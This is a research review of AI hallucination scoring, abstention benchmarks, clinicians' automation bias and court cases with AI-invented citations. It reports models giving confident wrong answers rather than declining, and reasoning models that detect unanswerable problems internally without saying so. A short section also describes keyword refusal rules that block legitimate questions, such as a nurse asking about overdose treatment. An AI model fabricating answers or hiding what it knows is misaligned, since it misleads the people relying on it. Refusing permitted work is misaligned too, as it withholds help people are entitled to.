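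One experiment tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered with and without a simple safeguard, which had it write two independent answers, judge whether they agreed and decline if they did not. When the questions included no information about scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

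The researchers then told the models how much credit they would earn for declining, at levels equivalent to c = 0, 1, 3 and 9. The safeguard now improved every model's score at every level. At c = 0, where the models had to answer, it chose the better of the two answers. The models also declined more often as c rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at c = 3 and c = 9, so they would have done better refusing every question. Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt is an easy refusal rule to add, but these results suggest it is too weak to use alone.

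The experiment shows which kind of scoring would reward a developer for adopting the safeguard, but not whether developers who changed their tests would produce models that guess less in ordinary use. The safeguard also cannot detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer twice.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The two claims may be compatible, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model's output and the correct one as a hallucination, which could include a refusal.

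A more practical objection is that test scores are only one source of the incentive. The same paper notes that developers also train models on human ratings and that people prefer responses that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that if training rewards long and confident text, the model learns to produce detailed fabrications. Better tests would not remove this incentive unless developers also changed the ratings.

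Using a single value of c is also a simplification. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing a lift's weight limit, and that overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student. A hospital would need different thresholds for questions about visiting hours and questions about doses.

Some test designers have since changed their scoring. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that ranks models, now bases 5% of its main index on how well a model avoids hallucinating in a factual test and 10% on its accuracy in the same test. The firm's version of a legal test from the company Harvey gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. Under this rule, leaving out a doubtful detail can raise a model's score, but declining the whole task can't,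 because declining also earns nothing.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis's factual test, AA-Omniscience, covers law, health, business and other fields. When the firm launched the test, it reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The leading models now give far more right answers than wrong ones, even though the firm has removed questions that had become too easy.

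Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and declines 9. Its rate is 12/(12 + 9), or 57%. If it then answers one of those 9 correctly, its rate rises to 12/(12 + 8), or 60%, with the same number of errors.

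The table's rates come from two Artificial Analysis articles, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) for GPT-6.2 Astra and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and the Gemini models. The firm's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to c = 1. The approximate figures, the shares of wrong answers and the last column are calculated from the published results.

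| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, all questions | Wrong, all questions | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | about 65–79% | about 12–20% | about 45–67 | below −30 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | about 12% | 67 | about −30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 4–5% | 54 | about 20 |
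| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | 46 | about 30 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is the best of these models if a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, and Gemini 4 Argon is the best if a wrong answer subtracts nine times as much. An organisation that picks a model by its net score is in effect setting c = 1, which is probably too low for a drug dose or a filing deadline. The last column may understate how well the models that guess would do, because they might decline more often if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

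A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it knows little and declines most questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. The rate also depends on settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium.

Developers' own hallucination rates may measure something else. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and then 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model. Rates this far apart cannot describe the same quantity, so a buyer comparing models needs to know the denominator of each.

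### When the passages do not contain the answer

AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall, but many legal and medical systems work from retrieved documents. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024) reports that inadequate passages can make a model less likely to decline. The paper separates two questions that earlier retrieval tests had often merged: whether the passages contained enough information to infer the answer, and whether the model answered correctly, declined or hallucinated. If the passages were sufficient, an error means the model used them badly, but if they were insufficient, it means the model should have declined or searched again.

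Passages are often insufficient, as Kim and colleagues' medical test showed. An insufficient passage can look like evidence if it is on the right subject, and the model may fill in what is missing.

A refusal rule can therefore test the passages before the model writes anything, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's confidence in its own answer. But the test can't detect law that the search has missed. In the pharmacy example from the opening section, last year's version of section 14 appears to answer the officer's question completely, so it would pass as sufficient even though the amendment requires the patient's consent.

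Some questions have no good answer in any document. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Larger models were little better than smaller ones at declining to answer. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at this, by 24% on average, even in maths and science, where that training is concentrated.

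A follow-up paper, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but often don't say so in their answers. This suggests that failing to decline is a bigger problem than failing to recognise unanswerable questions. The paper also proposes a way to make models decline more often. If the internal signal is reliable, developers can train models to decline when it appears.

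The low rates of the two Gemini models show that strong models can now decline to answer most questions when they don't know the answer. But the questions in AA-Omniscience have definite answers, so it can't measure whether these models will notice a missing detail, such as which kind of insurer wants a patient's record.

### What refusing costs

The basic rule values every refusal at zero, and AA-Omniscience likewise has no penalty for refusing. In practice a refusal can do harm. If it costs r points, the system should answer when:

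p > (c − r) / (1 + c)

With c = 9, the threshold is 90% if refusing carries no penalty and 50% if the penalty is 4 points. Suppose a parent asks whether a child who has swallowed some tablets needs to go to hospital. A bare refusal wastes time, and the parent may take it to mean there is no emergency. The system could instead decline to estimate the dose but tell the parent to call the poison control centre at once. That advice is sound whatever the tablets were, so the system does not need to be confident about the drug.

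People may also take a refused question to a worse tool. In the invented set of 100 questions, the 90% threshold leaves 60 unanswered. If all 60 go to a free chatbot that gets half of them wrong, the chatbot makes 30 errors and the original system makes 2. That total of 32 is more than the 28 errors the original system would have made by answering everything. If only 30 of the refused questions go to the chatbot, the total falls to 17. An organisation that counts only its own system's errors would report 2 in both cases.

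Refusal rules based on wording can also block legitimate questions and allow dangerous ones. A rule that blocks questions containing the word "overdose" will stop a nurse who asks how to treat one, but will allow a question about taking "twenty of these at once", which may be more dangerous. A law firm's rule against questions about "hiding assets" would stop a lawyer trying to find a debtor's hidden money. Such rules respond to the subject of a question, which is a poor guide to whether the model knows the answer. To find these mistakes, testers need pairs of questions that use the same words for different purposes and pairs that ask for the same thing in different words.

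A system can often give a partial answer instead of refusing. Kalai and colleagues mention expressing doubt, leaving out uncertain details and asking the user a question. In the pharmacy example, the system could ask, "Is this a health insurer or a life insurer?" Answering would take the officer a few seconds and remove the main uncertainty.

The model can also give a less specific answer. Someone unsure whether an event took place on 30 September may still know that it was in autumn. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) trains models to do this. A vaguer answer such as "the 1990s" may be good enough for the date of a precedent, but "within a few weeks" is no use to a lawyer who needs a filing deadline.

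### Passing the question to a person

Referring a question to a person preserves the chance of a useful answer. If a referral is worth v points on average, after subtracting the person's mistakes and time, the system should answer by itself only when:

p > (c + v) / (1 + c)

With c = 9 and v = 0.8, the threshold rises from 90% to 98%. The model in the invented example is never more than 95% confident, so it would refer all 100 questions and save no work. Staff can handle only a limited number of referrals. As the queue grows, answers arrive later and each referral is worth less, which lowers the threshold again.

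Suppose a system receives 100 questions and the staff can take 20. The system answers the 40 on which the model is most confident, refers 20 to the staff and refuses the other 40. The staff should take the questions for which a refusal would do the most harm, such as those from patients with urgent symptoms or from lawyers with a deadline that day. The model's confidence doesn't affect how much a referral helps, because the system won't answer any of these 60 questions itself.

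Referral also works only when something triggers it. In Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran's test of clinical advice, some potentially harmful answers passed every automatic check, so the system would have sent them straight to the user.

The value of a referral depends heavily on how accurate the person is. With c = 9, someone who is right 98% of the time adds 0.8 points per question (0.98 − 0.02 × 9), before subtracting anything for their time. Someone who is right 90% of the time adds nothing (0.90 − 0.10 × 9), so by this measure the referral is no better than a refusal.

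## Do human reviewers catch what the software misses?

Human reviewers catch some of the errors that software misses, but seeing a wrong answer makes them less accurate. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI tool's answer. On questions the tool got wrong, 52% of the physicians' first answers were right, but only 34% of their final answers were (calculated from the published counts). Their overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6% because the tool was usually right.

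### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's suggestion too readily, can lead to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes commission errors, in which a professional follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors, in which the professional fails to act because the system gave no prompt. In the pharmacy example from the opening section, a lawyer who approves the invented guidance note makes a commission error, and one who overlooks the amendment on psychiatric medicine because the draft left it out makes an omission error.

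Omissions are the most important errors for human reviewers to catch, because citation checkers and many validators test only what a draft contains. Evidence about omissions comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a study in which ten British readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at these cases less often and more briefly when they had the prompts, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The AI marked suspicious areas on images, so the size of the effect may differ for written drafts.

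### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with errors deliberately inserted in three of the six cases.

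Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy for the first-choice diagnosis was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

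These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases in the flawed group had correct recommendations. If both groups did equally well on those three, the raw gap of 11.6 points across all six cases implies a gap of about 23 points on the three with planted errors.

The trial shows the effect of replacing right advice with wrong advice. It had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone. Sánchez points out that it also cannot show whether the training helped, since every participant had received it.

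### Would reviewers do better without the advice?

An earlier study with a different kind of AI model did measure how clinicians performed unaided. Their accuracy on three diagnoses was 73.0% without AI, and a standard model raised it by 2.9 points, according to McKnight's Senior Living. A deliberately biased model lowered it to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, so bad advice can make clinicians less accurate than they would be with none.

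Reviewers can also reject good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had GPT-4 and conventional resources with physicians who had only the latter. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have prompted the model badly or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression. In a later experiment on treatment and testing decisions, 92 physicians did significantly better with GPT-4 than without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

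When a tool is more accurate than its reviewers, their review can make the final answers worse. In Chanda and colleagues' test, the tool was right in 87.5% of decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians' final answers. The physicians corrected or avoided about a third of the tool's errors, but also gave a wrong final answer in about 10% of the decisions the tool got right. The comparison favours the tool because the researchers excluded questions for which its search had not found enough evidence.

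### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Reviewers might do better if they knew which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups saw recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

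The rating was the average confidence of three models from different families. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry for the trial lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and gives the planned rules for the colours. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is higher but under 100%, and green only if all three confidence scores are 100%. If the benchmark accuracy is 85%, for example, scores of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75%, so the light is red. If the last score is 75% instead, the average is about 87% and the light is orange, even though that model's confidence is still below the benchmark.

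It is unclear whether the gain would last if the light were wrong. The researchers did not randomly vary the light's accuracy, and other models may recognise planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's own. GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters, so it may be confident in its own mistakes, and the other two models may share some of them. The breast-screening study also suggests that people look less carefully when a system gives no warning.

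The strict rule for green should at least make green lights on wrong answers rare. But if nearly every answer is orange, the colour gives a doctor little reason to check one answer more closely than another. The benchmark figure might still help when the light does not, although the trial did not test the two cues separately. A further trial could show some physicians a green light next to a planted error and measure how many accept the error.

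### Does experience protect reviewers?

Experience usually helps, but in a well-known experiment even very experienced radiologists made many more errors when the advice was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

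*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with text. Twenty radiology residents read reports of 15 fictional cases, each with a cancer risk estimate that was either right or deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right BI-RADS category and how often the residents recommended the right next step.

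| Reviewers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

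The advanced residents may have resisted better because the errors they were shown were easier to spot. The wrong risk estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points and contradicted the written findings. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had to interpret the images themselves. They also saw far more wrong suggestions than a system in clinical use would produce, and Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not compare them with radiologists working without AI.

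Other tests have found a smaller problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias "in its purest form" at a rate of about 7% in an experiment with pathologists' work. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but appeared to worsen its effects.

Reviewers' accounts of their own habits are weak evidence that they catch errors. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German trainee in general practice said of AI answers, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." The physicians in the Pakistani trials had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong advice still affected them.

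Reviewers may also lose skill if they rely on AI for long. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after, so other changes in that period could explain some of the decline.

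### Do displayed sources make people check?

Chanda and colleagues had physicians answer each question on their own, then showed them the tool's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. The physicians had to rate whether each passage supported the answer before keeping or changing their original choice.

| Situation | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
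|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, tool right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, tool wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The checking had some value. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and for 38 of them the majority found no supportive source. The tool was wrong on 13 of those 38 and on 11 of the other 154. Treating a missing supportive source as a warning would therefore have caught 13 of the 24 errors (54% recall and 34% precision).

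The other 11 wrong answers came with sources that seemed to support them. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question, and a reader who finds it may stop looking. Chanda and colleagues warn that such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation. They also cite an earlier experiment in which citations increased people's trust in answers even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random.

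The figures for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions. The researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible, which would make physicians more likely both to accept them and to see support in the sources. No group saw answers without sources, so the test cannot show whether displaying sources did more good than harm.

Explanations have had mixed effects too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a standard answer with little or no explanation. However, GPT-4's diagnoses were right in 80% of cases with the reasoning and 75%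 without it, so more accurate advice may account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, in a dermatology study of nearly 800 people, the AI's explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Experienced physicians' accuracy held steady, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from research on clinicians that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

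### Trials closer to ordinary practice

Two larger or more realistic trials found weaker signs of automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, a tool built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it.

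The tool also generated suggestions when the doctors could not see them, which gave the researchers a baseline. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Many apparent cases of automation bias may therefore be mistakes that the doctor would have made anyway. The 17-percentage-point difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from a 3-point decrease to a 37-point increase.

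The tool helped most on hard cases and lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter. But the researchers classed a case as hard if doctors without the tool had got it wrong, and only about three doctors attempted each case that way. Some cases will have looked hard or easy by chance, which exaggerates the pattern. The doctors also had no reference works to consult, with or without the tool, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the tool.

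*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of patient referrals in working clinics, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two medical centres in western China. In two of the three groups, a chatbot interviewed patients and wrote a report for the specialist with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot alone than when they had not used it.

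To check for copying, Tao and colleagues tested whether software could distinguish the specialists' notes for patients who had used the chatbot from those for patients who had not. The software did little better than chance, which they consider compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

That does not show that the specialists caught its errors. They averaged 15 seconds per report, so some may have ignored most of it. The trial also included no planted errors. If a few specialists copied a wrong diagnosis, their notes could still look like everyone else's.

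### What the results mean for lawyers and compliance staff

The law students in the randomised trial described earlier missed some false statements, although they could edit all their work before handing it in. The share they caught is unknown because the researchers counted only the errors that remained.

In compliance, reviewers in the access-control study described earlier were far more accurate when a tool summarised what each policy allowed. They were not checking a language model's answers, but the result shows that the way material is presented can greatly affect reviewers' accuracy.

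The difficulty of checking may also explain some of the differences between the medical trials. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a doctor can verify its output easily, for example by looking at a marked spot on an image, and helps less when the doctor must repeat all the reasoning behind a diagnosis to verify it. No trial has tested this directly, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to check.

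If the same is true in law, a reviewer should be good at finding invented cases, which a search can reveal, and worse at judging whether a real opinion supports a claim. An amendment missing from a compliance answer would be even harder to notice, because nothing in the draft indicates that it is missing.

### How to organise a review

One way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's answer. Columbia DBMI reports that in the dermatology study, even physicians deferred more when the AI's suggestion came first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in scores between the two orders in a trial with 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first and 82% when they answered first. Answers written with conventional resources alone scored 75%.

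The two results may be compatible. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI scored between 87% and 90% on its own, so deferring to it was usually right. The dermatology study is more relevant to safeguards, which have to work when the model is wrong. Deciding first is also not enough by itself. Chanda and colleagues' physicians all did so, but they still gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they were right and the tool was wrong.

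The model should not be given the reviewer's answer either. When physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial answered first, they pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI's list of diagnoses was supposed to be independent, but it contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI had not been given the physician's answer. When the AI had that answer, agreement between them was weak evidence that either was right.

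Before reading a draft brief, a lawyer could list the main legal questions, the governing statutes and any known exceptions, since writing a second version of every brief is impractical. Comparing the list with the draft might reveal omissions that a line-by-line review would miss, though none of these trials tested this method.

Chanda and colleagues' results suggest changing the question that reviewers answer when they open each cited source. Asking whether a passage "supports" the answer let many irrelevant details pass as evidence. A reviewer could instead mark the exact words that establish each claim and reject the claim if there are none, as some of the software checks described earlier do.

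A second reader helps most if the two readers make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, 16% of errors get past both readers, but if the same things mislead both, as many as 40% can. The second reader should therefore not see the first one's verdict. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

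Software can sometimes do part of the second reader's work. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also describes, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. AI support reduced reading work by 44%, and the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. The system analysed images for a single disease, so the trial does not show that a language model could replace a second lawyer.

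In a sampled audit, an expert checks a random selection of finished work to estimate how often the whole process fails. The audit catches only the errors in the sample. If 2% of answers contain a serious error, checking 50 answers has a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98^50), and checking 150 has a 95% chance.

Staff who handle cases one at a time may not notice a high error rate. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that when researchers later checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. In two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians kept trusting an AI's wrong classification of patients despite evidence against it. In the second experiment, they also did not notice that the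 treatment they were giving had no effect.

Reviewers may also be more careful if they know that someone may audit their work. Dratsch recommends making users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the radiology society RSNA.

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in their ordinary work, as the Pakistani trials did with test cases. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their estimated recall is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. The planted errors should include omissions as well as false statements, and someone must keep a list of them so that none reaches a court, a patient or a regulator.

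## What do records of real failures show about safeguards in use?

Lawyers have filed invented cases and false quotations despite specialised research tools, compulsory training and separate citation reviews. In most well-documented failures, nobody properly compared the draft with the cited sources before filing it. Court records can show which step failed, but not how often safeguards fail, because errors caught before filing usually leave no public record. The number of known cases fell during 2026, though there is little evidence that court rules or fines caused the decline.

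### A database of court decisions

The main record is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025. It includes decisions in which the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions involving alleged but unconfirmed AI use. It excludes false citations with other causes and errors that no court wrote about. Each entry is a decision, whether or not the court punished anyone, so a mild warning counts as much as a suspension.

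Charlotin's database contained 712 decisions in December 2025 and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 on 10 October, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported 2,334 by 23 November. The entries come from dozens of countries, but coverage is strongest in the United States, where court information is easier to obtain. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reported that a separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026.

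Vaquill downloaded the data in October and counted 1,492 US decisions, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Most of the others involved experts, judges or prosecutors. Decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 for 2026.

### Who files these documents, and with which tools

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases from the database in which lawyers had filed the material. The cases ran from June 2023 to early October 2025 and involved 129 law firms and government offices. Half of the 129 were solo practices, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

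These shares do not show that small firms make more errors per filing. Most American law firms are small, and Pfefferkorn had no figures on how many AI-assisted documents firms of each size file. Small firms may still be at greater risk because they have fewer people to check a draft.

Only 34 of the 114 cases named the tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, AI tools from Westlaw in 6 and tools from LexisNexis in 3. Vaquill later counted 587 cases involving lawyers, of which 117 named a tool. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. Specialised products therefore do not prevent these failures, but judging whether they are safer than ChatGPT would require data on how much lawyers use each one.

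The lawyer who made the mistake is often the person who identifies the tool, and may have a reason to blame a respectable source. Heather Hersh, whose case appears below, first told a federal appeals court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges looked up the case summaries in the free databases she named and found none of her false quotations.

### Which step failed

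Steven Howe's case shows that a long edit can miss false quotations. A court had appointed Howe to represent a man appealing his sentence for drug crimes. A member of Howe's staff uploaded case documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, which wrote a first draft of the brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious because the file he submitted was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

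In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the judges found that three quotations in a brief did not appear in the cited sources, although all three sources were real. The brief also stated that the court had reversed a sentencing increase in *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld one. Searching the sources for the quoted words would have exposed the false quotations, but checking only that the sources existed would not have. Howe admitted that he had not adequately verified the draft.

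The opinion shows that Howe used CoCounsel, but not whether the function he chose searched Westlaw's case law before generating text. The case is therefore good evidence that a product from a trusted legal publisher can produce false quotations, but weaker evidence that retrieval failed.

Richard Rollo, who signed a brief in a Delaware case about legal fees, chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), he used the tool to help draft and condense arguments and left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Five days after he filed the brief, opposing counsel reported invented citations and quotations in it.

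The correction Rollo filed the next day also failed, because it only removed the quotation marks from false statements of law and kept the statements. For example, Will (2026) notes in *Leiske v. Kidd* that the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for a principle about the financial interests of company managers, although that decision concerned the use of company money for personal benefit. Removing the quotation marks also made the error harder to detect, because there was no longer an exact phrase to search for.

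Rollo's firm had used the tool to revise the text of a brief. If a tool rewrites a draft after someone has checked the citations, it can introduce new errors. Pfefferkorn found one case in the database involving Grammarly and one involving ProWritingAid, both of which are editing tools. Social Science Space also warns that automated proofreading carries some risk. The final citation check should therefore follow the last AI edit.

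Sullivan & Cromwell, a well-known American law firm, had an AI policy and a general process for reviewing citations, two safeguards that should have worked independently. Its lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use AI tools, and its manual requires them to check every answer and citation. In April 2026, the partner Andy Dietderich told a bankruptcy court that an emergency motion contained hallucinations. In his letter, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces in *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026), he wrote that the firm's lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that the citation review had missed the errors.

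The review also missed mistakes that appeared to come from manual work. Lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the problems. Dietderich wrote in the letter that the firm tracks who has completed the training, but mentioned no similar record of who has checked each filing. Without such a record, a firm may not notice that someone has skipped the check.

Hersh's firm had given a court an even weaker assurance in June 2025. After a judge criticised her conduct in an earlier case, she swore that the firm had reinforced its professional standards, including through discussions of diligence and honesty. Those discussions had not created a mandatory check, and she later filed a reply brief in another case that contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, concluded that Hersh had taken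 no steps to verify the brief.

Learning about errors in one filing does not always prevent errors in the next. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes a court's findings that a lawyer at the large firm Gordon Rees knew one of her motions contained invented quotations and wrong citations, yet her next brief contained more. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm faced a new accusation after an earlier incident had cost it over $50,000. The new accusation is not a finding, and opponents are likely to read the firm's filings more closely than most.

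A review can also fail because the reviewer has too little time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a federal case in Delaware in which the local lawyer received, at the last minute, a brief containing false authorities. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but did not fine the local lawyer, who had accepted responsibility. Checking 30 citations at five minutes each would take two and a half hours, so a firm that wants its last reviewer to check them needs to send the document with at least that much time to spare.

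### Failures outside court

Opposing parties have a strong reason to look for mistakes in court filings, but reports and medical notes usually have no such reader. In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a review of the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The review, by the consulting firm Deloitte, cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

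Deloitte produced a corrected version of the report that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and it agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. Neither Deloitte, when it reviewed the original report, nor the department, when it accepted it, had caught references that one specialist reader recognised as false.

In May 2025, journalists at the news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies cited in an American government report on children's health did not exist. The government replaced the references. Some web addresses in the report contained markers typical of ChatGPT, but officials did not confirm that anyone had used it.

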